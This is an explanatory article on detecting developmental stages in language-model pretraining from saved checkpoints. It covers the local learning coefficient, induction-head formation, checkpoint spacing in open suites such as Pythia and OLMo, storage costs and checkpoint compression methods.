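# Detecting developmental stages in frontier-scale language model pretraining

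## What is developmental stage detection, and why is it harder on a large run?

Developmental stage detection is the attempt to work out when a neural network passed from one kind of learning to another, using copies of the network saved during training. It works reasonably well in small models. A language model with a few million parameters first learns which word fragments tend to follow which, then common phrases, and later how to reuse names that appeared earlier in the text. A number computed from the saved copies levels off between these developments. Researchers call the wider field developmental interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability work for AI safety, gives two typical questions: whether a capability arrives in something like a phase transition, and what stages come before a particular mechanism forms. Whether researchers can answer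 such questions for the largest language models depends on how much computation the measurements need at that size, and on whether models that large still develop in stages.

### The vocabulary and the procedure

Pretraining is the long first phase of building a language model, when the model learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text. A token is the unit in which the model handles text, and can be a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. At each step, the training software measures the model's loss on a new batch of text, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights, the numbers that make up the model) in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss is a penalty for bad predictions, calculated as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text.

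The size of each change to the weights depends on the learning rate, which rises and falls over the run according to the learning-rate schedule. The optimizer, the algorithm that decides how to change each weight, usually keeps running averages of its earlier corrections. Resuming a run exactly where it stopped requires these averages, called the optimizer state, but most measurements of the model require only the weights.

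A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in training, sometimes with the optimizer state. A checkpoint statistic is any number that researchers compute from a checkpoint to follow development. They compute it on a probe dataset, a set of text or tasks that stays the same across checkpoints so that they can attribute changes in the statistic to the model rather than the data.

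A developmental stage is a stretch of training in which the model's behaviour or internal structure changes in one characteristic way. To find the boundaries between stages, researchers save the model often, compute the same statistic at every save, and plot it against training time. Places where the curve levels off or turns are candidate boundaries. The curve doesn't show what changed, so researchers then examine the model on either side of each candidate. A simple example is *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026), which followed models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters through 2,000 steps, with a save every 100 steps and a grammar test, BLiMP, at each save. BLiMP consists of sentence pairs, one acceptable and one not. A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing yields 50%.

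Developers can sometimes identify stages from the loss, which they all log, but a model can also change while its loss stays flat. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) studied transformers (the standard architecture for language models) whose loss stays flat for a while and then drops abruptly. During the plateau, the models' attention, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, was already moving towards the arrangement the task required. Intervening directly on attention changed the length of the plateau.

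### A worked case at three million parameters

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, applied the whole procedure to a model small enough to examine thoroughly. The model is a transformer with about 3 million parameters and two layers, each with eight attention heads, which are separate channels for moving information between tokens. The team left out the feed-forward blocks that make up much of an ordinary transformer so that they could compare their results with earlier findings about which structures form in attention-only models. Training ran for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection, at a constant learning rate, and took around six hours on a single A100 GPU. The team saved a checkpoint every 10 steps, for a total of 5,000, but used only one in ten for most of the analysis.

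Their statistic was the local learning coefficient (LLC), which comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different parameter settings give the same function. The LLC measures degeneracy, the extent to which weights can change without changing what the model computes. It is lower when more directions in weight space leave the loss unchanged. It can therefore also serve as a measure of complexity, and a rising LLC loosely means that the model is using more of its weights.

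To find boundaries, the team lightly smoothed the LLC curve, took its slope against the logarithm of the step number, and marked the points where the slope was at or near zero. The logarithm corrects for slower change later in training. This gave four boundaries and five stages.

| Steps | Main change in the model | Change in loss | Change in LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | Bigrams | −2.33 | +26.4 |
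| 900–6,500 | Common n-grams | −1.22 | +22.5 |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads | −0.18 | −1.57 |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads | −0.40 | +8.62 |
| 17,000–50,000 | Not determined | −0.34 | +1.77 |

The labels in the second column come from separate tests. A bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens, and a model that knows only bigrams predicts the next token from the current one alone. The model's predictions matched the bigram frequencies in its training data most closely around step 900. N-grams are longer runs of tokens. Between steps 900 and 6,500, the model became much better at completing common sequences of three and four tokens, which requires knowing the order of the tokens. Erasing the model's information about position barely changed its loss up to step 900, but raised the loss substantially after that.

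From step 6,500 to step 17,000, the model formed a single mechanism, the induction circuit, which continues a pattern that has already occurred in the same text. For example, this model splits the name "Dursley" into three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley". A previous-token head in the first layer tags each token with the one before it, so "urs" carries the tag "D". When "D" appears again, an induction head in the second layer finds the earlier token with the matching tag and raises the probability of "urs". Two first-layer heads attended increasingly to the preceding token from step 6,500 on, and two second-layer heads completed the circuit after step 8,500. Over the same period, the model's loss on the 500th token of a passage fell relative to its loss on the 50th, as expected if the model had begun to use earlier parts of the passage to predict later ones.

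The stage boundaries don't stand out on the loss curve, which is why a second statistic was useful. More than half of the fall in loss came in the first 900 steps, under 2% of the run, while the 10,500 steps in which the induction circuit formed account for about an eighth of it. Boundaries are sometimes easier to see in the loss. In a companion experiment, a transformer of about 50,000 parameters learned to solve regression problems, and two of its four boundaries were clearly visible there. In the language model, the LLC fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, so by this measure the model got simpler while new structure was forming in it. Hoogland and colleagues suspect some interaction between heads, but the theory behind their method mainly describes transitions in which the LLC rises, and they leave the question open.

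The division into stages seems mostly reliable for the early part of training. The team repeated the training with five different seeds, which changed the random starting weights and the order of batches, and the first four stages appeared every time. The last stage split further in three of the five runs, and the LLC estimates that late in training were too noisy to interpret. The exact boundaries also depend on how often one saves checkpoints, how much one smooths, whether one uses the logarithm of time, and how close to zero counts as zero. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may matter too. This one had a vocabulary of only 5,000, which makes individual bigrams more frequent, and the researchers think this may have sharpened the plateau at step 900.

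A structure can also begin forming before the stage in which its effects appear. The heads of the induction circuit had started to connect with one another during the n-gram stage, before anything changed in the model's outputs or in where the heads attended. The stages also leave out some of what the model learned. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied the same model with a finer measurement of how small disturbances to each attention head vary together with changes in the loss on particular tokens. They recovered the induction circuit and found a structure the first study had missed, which distinguishes spaces by how many other spaces come before them. They named it the "spacing fin" after its shape in their plots. It had begun to separate from everything else by step 9,000 and was still changing shape well after step 17,000, so its development did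 not line up with the stage boundaries. Wang and colleagues name the size of the model as their main limitation. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) has since extended related measurements to models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and groups of tokens that belonged together in a 14-million-parameter model still did so in the larger ones.

### The same procedure at a trillion parameters

A frontier model is several hundred thousand times the size of the one in the worked case. A hypothetical run, called the reference run, illustrates the difference. It trains a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. With batches of 20 million tokens, this takes one million steps, and saving every 1,000 steps produces about a thousand checkpoints. Some real runs have had similar step counts. Pythia and OLMo are families of open models, each with a checkpoint suite, which is a publicly released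 series of checkpoints from its training runs. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), the last checkpoint included is step 143,000 for Pythia, 928,646 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, and 1,413,814 for the first phase of OLMo 3.

The reference run saves a checkpoint every 20 billion tokens, which is four times as many tokens as the small model was trained on in total. If stages took the same number of tokens at any scale, the bigram stage would end within five steps and the induction circuit would be complete long before the first checkpoint. If they took the same share of the run, the bigram stage would last 18,000 steps and include 18 checkpoints. Neither assumption has much support, but the gap between them suggests how little we can infer about a large run from a small one.

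Four things get harder with size: storing the saves, computing the statistics, choosing the text and reading the signal.

Hoogland and colleagues could save a copy of their model every 10 steps because each copy takes up only about 13 megabytes, at four bytes per weight. A copy of the reference model takes up 2 terabytes even at two bytes per weight, excluding the optimizer state. Developers of larger models therefore keep fewer copies. Pythia-1.4B has 154, according to *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026): one before training, one at each power of two up to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps after that. On that schedule, the small model's previous-token stage, from step 6,500 to step 8,500, would contain two copies, which is too few to locate where a slope reaches zero.

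Running measurements on the checkpoints also takes computing time. For the small model, estimating the LLC across the run took about 200 GPU-hours, more than thirty times as long as the training. For the repeat runs, the team sampled less and reduced this to roughly the time training took. Researchers using statistics that need less compute also skip checkpoints. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), on how attention heads come to handle ambiguous words, covers all 154 checkpoints of the 14-million-parameter Pythia but only 20 for the bigger models in the family, and *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* uses 19 for Pythia-1.4B. The other checkpoints were available to download, so they were probably left out to save computing time.

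The variety of the training text also makes detection harder. A frontier model trains on web pages, program code, mathematics and dozens of languages, and a development that concerns one of these can disappear in an average over all of them. Spacing tokens, for instance, are the most common kind in some collections of code, so a probe dataset of novels would probably have given little sign of the spacing fin. Some developments are not visible in the general loss and show up only on a task that somebody thought to include. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), for example, tested OLMo 2 models on comparing entities and found that they first used a shortcut based on frequency and then one based on position. The order was the same from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, though only the 13- and 32-billion-parameter models went on to learn the task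 itself.

Noise is another difficulty. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a 500-million-parameter model trained first on artificial data beat its ordinary counterpart by 2.93 points on BLiMP at step 10,000, but averaged over six checkpoints between steps 5,000 and 10,000, it scored 0.28 points lower. Averages over a range of other tasks were much steadier, so a broader probe dataset helps. Averaging over checkpoints also helps, but it blurs the timing of changes, which is what stage detection is meant to find.

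Repeated training runs separated real stages from accidents in the small model, but no developer is likely to train a trillion-parameter model five times for that purpose. Smaller models can partly substitute for those repeated runs. *Logic Before Language* (2026), drawing on earlier work with checkpoint suites, reports that skills appear in broadly the same order across seeds, model families and training mixtures. Smaller models are less helpful with bends in the curve caused by the training recipe. The small language model was trained at a constant learning rate, whereas large runs generally raise the rate, hold it steady and then lower it. The loss tends to drop when the learning rate does, whether or not the model has entered a new stage.

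## How often must a run be saved, and how finely were the open runs saved?

A change that starts and finishes between two checkpoints looks like a single jump, and a change that also reverses before the second checkpoint doesn't show up at all. How often a developer needs to save therefore depends on how quickly the model changes, which is hard to know before the run.

### What the gaps hide

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tested five Pythia models, with 70 to 410 million parameters, on random sequences that occur twice, and measured how much better each model predicted the second occurrence than the first. At step 512 (1.07 billion tokens), the advantage was 0.022 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). At the next save, step 1,000, it was 9.7 nats, and the score for induction heads had risen from 0.019 to 0.93 out of a maximum of 1. Nearly all of the change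 happened within those 488 steps, but the public checkpoints can't show whether it took 40 steps or 400.

The saves do show some of the order of events. By step 512, the score for previous-token heads, which the induction circuit needs, had already reached 0.37, about ten times its starting level. Researchers can tell which of two developments came first if a save falls between them, but they need several saves during a development to measure how long it took.

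If the first checkpoint is saved too late, a study can miss a whole stage. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* tracked how strongly models prefer correct word forms, such as "I love books" over "I love book". Pythia went through three phases: a flat start, a rise that began before 100 million tokens, and a plateau that began somewhere between 1 and 10 billion. The study's first OLMo 2 checkpoint was at step 1,000, about 4 billion tokens in, when any flat start like Pythia's would already have ended. OLMo 2 appeared to have only two phases, with the flat start and the rise merged into one.

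*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the effect of missing saves. It studied the output layer, which turns a model's final internal state into a score for every possible next token, and broke the layer's weights down into patterns shared by groups of tokens. In Pythia-1B, 24% of these patterns were strong early in training and then faded. Repeating the analysis without the saves before step 256 lowered that figure to 0.02%. OLMo-2-7B, whose first available save is at step 150, also has almost no fading patterns. They may never have formed, or they may have formed and faded before that save. Missing saves are probably not the whole explanation, because most of OLMo's patterns peak late in training, while most of Pythia's peak at the first remaining save when the early ones are left out.

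*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) faced the same ambiguity with the smallest SmolLM2 models. These models showed little of the compression of internal representations that the paper found in OLMo 2, and the paper suggests that this is partly because the SmolLM2 checkpoints start late.

Frequent saves also help researchers spot faulty checkpoints. The public Pythia-1B checkpoint at step 116,000 seems to have a faulty output layer. He and colleagues took internal states from step 47,000 and decoded them with the output layers of later checkpoints. The loss was 2.50 nats with the layer from step 102,000, 5.55 with the one from step 116,000, and 2.95 with the one from step 130,000. Pythia-160M showed no such spike in loss. Models do sometimes lose an ability suddenly late in training, so a researcher with widely spaced saves could easily mistake a faulty checkpoint for a real loss of ability. The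 simplest check is to look at the saves on either side.

### Even and logarithmic spacing

If a run saves every Δ steps, the date of an event at step *t* is uncertain by up to Δ steps, or Δ/*t* as a proportion. On the reference run Δ is 1,000, so the uncertainty is 100% at step 1,000, 10% at step 10,000 and 0.2% at step 500,000. This spacing is very coarse at the start of training, when models change fast, and very fine late in training, when they usually change slowly.

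With logarithmic spacing, each save's step number is a fixed multiple *r* of the previous one. The proportional uncertainty is *r* − 1 throughout, and a run of *T* steps needs about ln *T* / ln *r* saves. With *r* = 2, the reference run needs only 20 saves after the start, but the last is at step 524,288, which leaves almost half the run without a checkpoint. With *r* = 1.05, it needs about 280 saves, enough to date any event to within 5%.

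Combining the two schedules works better than using either alone. After step 20,000, a 5% interval is longer than 1,000 steps, so the even schedule is finer. A developer could save at every step up to 20, then at 5% intervals up to step 20,000, and then every 1,000 steps. This takes about 160 saves in the first 20,000 steps, compared with 20 on the even schedule, and adds about 14% to the total number of checkpoints.

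Pythia's schedule is also a mixture, but it is much coarser early on. Up to step 2,000, the step number roughly doubles from one save to the next. Only one save falls between steps 512 and 2,000, when copying and several other abilities appear.

Some statistics need even spacing. In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) tested how well a model's recent weight changes predict the next ones. The results are easiest to interpret if each change covers the same amount of training. They used Pythia checkpoints spaced 1,000 steps apart, with five intervals of history and a prediction five intervals ahead. Their first usable point was step 7,000, after most of the developments described above.

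### What the open suites contain

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, repeated the five smallest Pythia sizes with nine new random seeds each, adding about 7,000 checkpoints on the original schedule. They stopped at 410 million parameters to save computation. Earlier collections with several seeds are smaller or less varied. Stanford's ten GPT-2 runs have 600 checkpoints each but cover only two sizes, 124 and 355 million parameters. MultiBERTs, a set of 25 models of an older type, has intermediate checkpoints for only five of its runs, with 28 for each. Another team trained ten Llama-2 models with different seeds and analysed 21 checkpoints, but did not release them.

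The newest suite in the table below is OLMo 3. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) chose it for *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* as the most capable recent model with public pretraining checkpoints, and checked their results on Apertus, a multilingual model.

| Suite | Sizes | Saves in each run | First save after the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14M–12B | 154: powers of two to step 512, then every 1,000 steps | Step 1 (2M tokens) |
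| PolyPythias | 14M–410M, ten seeds each | 154, on the same schedule | Step 1 (2M tokens) |
| OLMo 2 | 1B–32B | 7B: a few before step 1,000, then every 1,000 steps in the early part | 7B: step 150 (0.6B tokens) |
| OLMo 3 | 7B, 32B | 7B: every 1,000 steps (4B tokens), so about 1,400 in the main phase | 7B: step 1,000 (4B tokens) |
| Apertus | 8B | Every 210B tokens | 210B tokens |
| LLM360 Amber | 7B | 360, numbered in order | Not labelled by step |
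| SmolLM3 | 3B | Every 40,000 steps (94B tokens) | Step 40,000 (94B tokens) |
| TinyLlama | 1.1B | None between the start and step 5,000 | Step 5,000 (10B tokens) |

The first save ranges from 2 million tokens into training in Pythia to 210 billion in Apertus, a factor of about 100,000. Few suites are therefore suitable for studying the start of training. He et al. needed several saves around step 1,000. They used Pythia and OLMo 2 and considered nine other suites but used none of them, most of which had too few early saves. OLMo 3 has none between step 0 and step 1,000, the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA previews begin at step 2,500, and the first OLMo has fewer saves before step 1,000 than OLMo 2.

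Other runs had poor documentation or awkward formats. Amber's checkpoints are labeled with a serial number instead of the training step, and Cerebras-GPT has no documented schedule for its early checkpoints. Crystal, Amber's sister model, needs its own loading code and splits its checkpoints by training phase. Developers could avoid these problems with almost no effort when saving checkpoints.

Coarse saves are enough to compare the order in which models learn skills, but they are less useful for dating when something first appears. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared that order across four model families using only about 20 checkpoints per model, from at most the first trillion tokens. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for directions in a model's internal activity that steer it towards a trait such as malice or flattery, and could extract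 them from OLMo 3 at 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. OLMo 3 has about three saves before that point, so the team could at least see extraction fail on earlier checkpoints. Apertus's first save comes at about sixteen times as many tokens, which is too late to check the date.

All of these suites are far below frontier scale. The largest model in the table with logarithmically spaced early saves is Pythia-12B, which has about 1/80 of the reference model's parameters and was trained on 1/67 as many tokens.

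### Where one event would fall on the reference run

He et al. found that Pythia's output layer reorganises between about step 512 and step 1,600, or between 1.1 and 3.4 billion tokens. The exact limits depend partly on the method, which only considers windows that begin at a save and span a factor of about three. Only two of Pythia's checkpoints, at steps 512 and 1,000, fall inside this window. Its location seems fairly secure, since 20 of the team's 21 separate fits to Pythia models placed the reorganisation there and the other placed it in the next window.

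On the reference run, the number of saves in this window depends on whether timing follows the share of training completed, the number of steps or the number of tokens.

| If timing follows | Window on the reference run | Saves every 1,000 steps | Saves at powers of two | Saves at 5% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training | Steps 3,600–11,300 | 8 | 2 | About 23 |
| Number of steps | Steps 512–1,600 | 1 | 2 | About 23 |
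| Number of tokens | Steps 54–170 | 0 | 2 | About 23 |

Evenly spaced checkpoints may capture the event reasonably well or miss it entirely, depending on which rule is right. Logarithmically spaced checkpoints cover it equally well under each rule, because the rules move the window without changing the ratio between its two ends.

We can't tell from the Pythia models whether an event's timing depends on the step, the token count or the share of training completed. They all used the same batch size and number of steps, so an event that comes at the same step in every model also comes at the same token count and share of training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* found, for example, that copying appeared by about 2.1 billion tokens in all five models.

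*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) varied the batch size and the context size, which is the number of tokens in each training sequence. With larger batches, induction heads formed after fewer steps but more tokens, so doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps before they form by less than half. The reference run's batches are almost ten times as large as Pythia's. If the pattern holds over that range, and if the output layer behaves like induction heads, the event in the output layer would fall between the last two rows of the table, and the even schedule would include at most one save during it.

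Comparisons between model families suggest that share of training predicts the timing of changes better than step count does. In OLMo-2-7B, the output layer changed most between steps 9,000 and 28,000, or 1–3% of the main phase. Pythia's timing would predict steps 512 to 1,600 if matched by step count, and about 3,300 to 10,500 if matched by share of training. The second range is closer but still too early. This is weak evidence because the OLMo window was not clearly distinguishable from chance (p = 0.12), and the two models differ in architecture, tokenizer, data, optimizer and schedule. The study of word forms found a similar pattern. The plateau began after about ten times as many tokens in OLMo 3 as in Pythia, and OLMo 3's run was about twenty times longer.

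The same study found that the models' representations of words settled a third of the way through training in both Pythia and OLMo 3, after about 100 billion and 2 trillion tokens respectively. But the study measured how similar each checkpoint was to the final one, which depends on where the run ends. Representations will therefore tend to settle at a similar fraction of training by this measure, whatever the model is learning.

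There is also reason to doubt that the share of training completed could matter so early. A run's planned length affects training mainly through the learning-rate schedule, and the learning rate has hardly begun to fall in the first 1% of the run. He and colleagues trained four small models on the schedule of a full 143,000-step Pythia run, and after 4,769 steps the learning rate was still within 0.2% of its peak. Two runs that differ only in planned length should therefore reach an early event at about the same step. If OLMo reaches it later than Pythia, the cause is more likely something else in the training recipe.

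The learning rate is one candidate. In the same small models, raising the output layer's learning rate fourfold moved the typical peak of that layer's patterns from step 64 to step 32, and cutting it to a quarter moved the peak to step 128. Halving the warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises, made no difference. The models were saved at steps that were powers of two, so these shifts are known only to within a factor of about two.

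Probably none of the three rules is exactly right, so a developer who doesn't want to miss early events should plan for the earliest case and save checkpoints well before step 100.

### Why a checkpoint can't stand in for a smaller training run

Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, tested whether the checkpoints of one run can be treated as a series of models trained on increasing amounts of data. They trained one model on 20 billion tokens and another on 40 billion, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule, and compared them with checkpoints from a 160-billion-token run at the same token counts. They scored all four on general language tasks, then fine-tuned each on 100,000 question-and-answer examples and tested it on the two easiest levels of MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The MATH columns give the percentage of problems that a model solved at least once in sixteen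 tries.

| Model | Language tasks (%) | MATH level 1 (%) | MATH level 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20B tokens, full run | 46.43 | 17.85 | 15.10 |
| 20B tokens, checkpoint | 46.07 | 11.44 | 12.64 |
| 40B tokens, full run | 49.38 | 17.96 | 14.88 |
| 40B tokens, checkpoint | 49.06 | 9.38 | 8.72 |

The checkpoints did worse on every measure. The gap was about a third of a percentage point on language tasks, but on mathematics the 40-billion-token checkpoint solved little more than half as many problems as the full run. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the parts of training that a mid-run model hasn't had yet, mainly the final lowering of the learning rate. The experiment is small, with one long run and two token counts. With a single try, every model solved under 4% of the problems, too few to support much of a conclusion. The scores from sixteen tries are more convincing because all four comparisons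 go the same way.

This matters most when researchers compare runs. If a small model finishes training with an ability that a large model's checkpoint lacks at the same token count, the reason may be that the large model's learning rate has not been lowered yet. For the same reason, some abilities probably appear later in tests on checkpoints than they would if a developer stopped the run early and lowered the learning rate to finish it. Comparisons between checkpoints of one run are safer while the learning rate is steady.

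Early checkpoints can also mislead a developer who is choosing between training recipes. In He and colleagues' small models, the run with the fastest-learning output layer had a loss 1.20 nats lower than the standard run at 0.27 billion tokens. By 10 billion tokens, all the runs had losses within 0.06 nats of each other.

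## What does it cost to store dense checkpoints, and how far can they be compressed?

Storing all 1,000 checkpoints of the reference run would take 2 petabytes (a petabyte, or PB, is 1,000 terabytes) for the weights alone, and 14 PB with the optimizer state. Large runs typically compute with a 2-byte copy of each weight. Adam, the most common optimizer, also keeps a more precise 4-byte copy and two running averages, one of the gradient (the correction computed from each batch) and one of its square, at 4 bytes each. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, put the total at 14 bytes per parameter, which is 14 TB per save for the reference model. A survey, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), gives a checkpoint size of 980 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model, which is also 14 bytes per parameter. The extra early saves suggested in the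 previous section would raise the totals to about 2.3 PB and 16 PB.

*ExCP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that storing Pythia-12B's 154 checkpoints with their optimizer states, about 11 TB, would cost $5,000 a month on a general cloud server. At that price, storing the reference run's weights (2 PB) would cost about $900,000 a month, and storing its full saves (14 PB) about $6.4 million. A frontier developer would probably pay much less because it can move old saves to its own hard disks, and it may already have the space. Meta's storage system for the Llama 3 training run had a capacity of 240 PB across 7,500 servers (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). The reference run's weights would fill less than 1% of that, and the full saves about 6%.

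### Why developers save, and what they keep

Developers save checkpoints mainly to recover from crashes. Han and colleagues note that 419 unexpected failures interrupted Llama 3 training over 54 days, about one every three hours. After a software crash, the contents of the machine's main memory usually survive, so the job can restart from a copy kept there. If a whole machine fails, developers need a copy on another machine, and if a rack of machines loses power, they need one in permanent storage elsewhere.

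Frequent saves limit how much work is lost in a crash. DeepSeek's cluster, described in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), typically saves every five minutes and finishes writing within seconds, at over 10 GiB per second from each machine. If the reference run took 90 days, saving every 1,000 steps would mean a save about every two hours, while saving every five minutes would produce nearly 26,000 checkpoints, or about 360 PB. For most of the run, a developer that saves every five minutes therefore already writes more checkpoints than stage detection needs, and only has to keep some that it would otherwise delete. The exception is the start of training, because five minutes would be about 39 steps and a schedule with 5% intervals needs more frequent saves until about step 800.

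Saving also no longer slows training much. Modern systems copy the weights and optimizer state from the GPUs to main memory, then let training continue while another process writes them to disk. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in production at ByteDance, each save of a 405-billion-parameter model on 8,960 GPUs paused training for 0.59 seconds and took 51 seconds to complete. At that rate, a full save of the reference model would take about two minutes. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) lets the next training step start before the copy to main memory is complete. Bandwidth can still be a problem, because every GPU writes at once. Meta's storage system could sustain 2 TB per second and peak at 7 TB per second, but Llama 3's checkpoints saturated it for short periods.

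Developers have published less about how long they keep old saves. Han and colleagues' system deletes temporary copies in memory once a full save has reached permanent storage. At 360 PB per run, most developers probably delete most of their crash-recovery saves from disk too. ByteDance, however, keeps all its checkpoint files to trace what happened in a run. Evaluation jobs usually download a new checkpoint soon after it appears, and few people read it after that, so the company moves older files from fast solid-state drives to hard disks.

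ByteDance also uses its checkpoints for much more than crash recovery. Over six months, its jobs reloaded checkpoints onto a different arrangement of GPUs 1,870 times to resume pretraining and 19,844 times to evaluate a model. A developer like this already has the software to load intermediate checkpoints for separate tests.

### Lossless compression

Lossless compression makes a file smaller while allowing every bit to be recovered. It works on model weights because some of their bits are predictable. Many large models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the power of two that sets the number's rough size) and seven for the fraction (where the number's size falls between that power of two and the next).

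Hershcovitch, Wood and colleagues (2024) found in *ZipNN* that typical models use only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents, and that 12 of these cover almost 99.9% of the weights. Their program separates the exponents from the other bits (byte grouping), then applies Huffman coding, a form of entropy coding that gives the most common values the shortest codes. The exponents shrink to about a third of their size, but the signs and fractions are close to random and hardly shrink. With 2-byte weights, the exponent is half of each number, so the file shrinks to ½ × 33% + ½ × 100%, or about 67% of its original size. With 4-byte weights, the exponent is only a quarter of each number, so the file shrinks to about 83%.

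Storing only the differences between consecutive saves reduces the size further. The usual method is XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 0 where they match and 1 where they don't. Most weights keep the same sign and a similar exponent from one save to the next, so those parts of the result are mostly zeros. *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (Heilper and Singer, 2025) applied XOR to consecutive checkpoints of Amber, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, then coded the exponents and fractions separately. This reduced the data to as little as 38% of its original size, and later checkpoints compressed best. *Lossless Compression for LLM Tensor Incremental Snapshots* (Waddington and Constantinescu, 2024) analysed six public checkpoint series, including one from the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. Its program, LMC, combines XOR and byte grouping with a new Huffman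 code for every 64 KiB of data, and stores a block of identical bytes as one byte and a count. LMC reduced the data to about 60% of its original size.

XOR can make a small change look large because neighbouring numbers can differ in many bits, just as 1,999 and 2,000 differ in every digit. *ULPack* (Ashok, 2026) avoids this by numbering all the representable values in order and storing how many places each weight has moved. The weight's exponent in the earlier save partly predicts the size of the move. The decoder already has that save, so ULPack can use a different code for each exponent without storing anything extra. On part of BLOOM, with saves 1,000 steps apart, this reduced the size to 33% of the original, compared with 45% for ZipNN applied to the XOR of the same saves.

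That 33% comes from the last 3% of BLOOM's training, when the weights were changing slowly. With saves 10,000 steps apart, the compressed size fell from 67% of the original early in training to 46% near the end. Compression therefore helps least early in training, when dense saves are most useful. More frequent saves compress slightly better, with the average falling from 57% to 53% when the gap was halved to 5,000 steps. Twice as many saves would therefore take up about 1.85 times as much space. If the reference run compresses as well as BLOOM did, its weights would shrink from 2 PB to between 0.7 and 1.1 PB.

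Better lossless methods probably won't improve on this by much, because the lowest bits of each change are nearly random and Ashok found that checkpoints older than the previous one add almost no useful information. Ashok's program is slow, at about 43 MB per second on one processor core, or 13 hours for 2 TB. But it compresses each block of weights separately, so a developer could spread the work over many cores.

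A stored difference is useless without the save it refers to. If every save depends on the one before, a researcher who wants checkpoint 900 may have to rebuild hundreds of others first, and one damaged file would make every later checkpoint unrecoverable. Hershcovitch and colleagues tested storing a full save every five or ten checkpoints and computing each difference from the latest full save. This compresses less well than taking differences between consecutive saves but still much better than compressing each save alone, and a researcher can open any checkpoint by reading at most two files.

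Much higher ratios are possible when saves are only a few steps apart. *BITSNAP* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from a full save, then uses one bit per weight to mark which weights have changed since, and stores new values only for those. If a fraction *c* of the weights has changed, each weight takes an average of 1/8 + 2*c* bytes instead of 2. With 15% changed, as between two consecutive steps of the small model GPT-2 Medium, the file is 4.7 times smaller. The advertised ratio of 16 is the limit when nothing changes, and the reported results came close to it only for a save one step after the full one. Within ten steps the ratio was still above 8. Far more weights would change over the reference run's 1,000-step gaps, and the method no longer makes the file smaller once 93.75% of them have changed.

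### Lossy compression

Lossy methods discard some information and shrink checkpoints much more. Li and colleagues' method, ExCP, compresses the weights and the optimizer state together in four steps:

1. Subtract the previous save, as restored from its compressed form, from the current weights.
2. Set small differences to zero, with a lower threshold for weights that have recently had large gradients. Then set the optimizer's running averages to zero wherever the average gradient is small or the weight's difference is already zero.
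3. Sort the remaining values into 15 clusters and replace each value with the number of its cluster, which takes 4 bits.
4. Compress the result with 7-Zip, an ordinary archiving program.

The team trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on about a twentieth of the usual data, and this method reduced each save from 4.53 GB to 0.06 GB, a ratio of about 70. Storage for each parameter's weight and two running averages fell from 96 bits to less than 1.5 bits in total. The model's average score on six benchmarks barely changed, from 43.1 to 42.9. When the team used the same pruning to remove small weights instead of small changes, the average fell to 30.0.

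*An Efficient Compression of Deep Neural Network Checkpoints* (Kim and Belyaev, 2025) replaced the last step by training a small neural network to predict each 4-bit code from the codes around the same position in the previous save. This raised the compression ratio to about 90. Peng and colleagues compress the optimizer state less aggressively. They sort its values into up to 16 groups, then record each value's group in 4 bits and its position within the group in 8. This halves the size, but resuming from such a save still changed the loss by about 4.5%.

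| Method | What it compresses | Size left | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hershcovitch and colleagues | One save, exactly | 67% in bfloat16 | Llama 3.1, BLOOM and others |
| Waddington and Constantinescu | Differences, exactly | About 60% | Six series, 110M–176B |
| Heilper and Singer | Differences, exactly | 38% at best | Amber, 6.7B |
| Ashok | Differences, exactly | 33–79% | Parts of BLOOM and Amber; two small models |
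| Peng and colleagues, weights | Differences over 1–10 steps, exactly | 6–12% | GPT-2 Medium |
| Peng and colleagues, optimizer | Optimizer state, with loss | About 50% | GPT models up to 3B |
| Li and colleagues | Full saves, with loss | 1.4%; about 4% | Pythia-410M; PanGu-π 1B and 7B |
| Kim and Belyaev | Full saves, with loss | About 1.1% | Pythia-410M |

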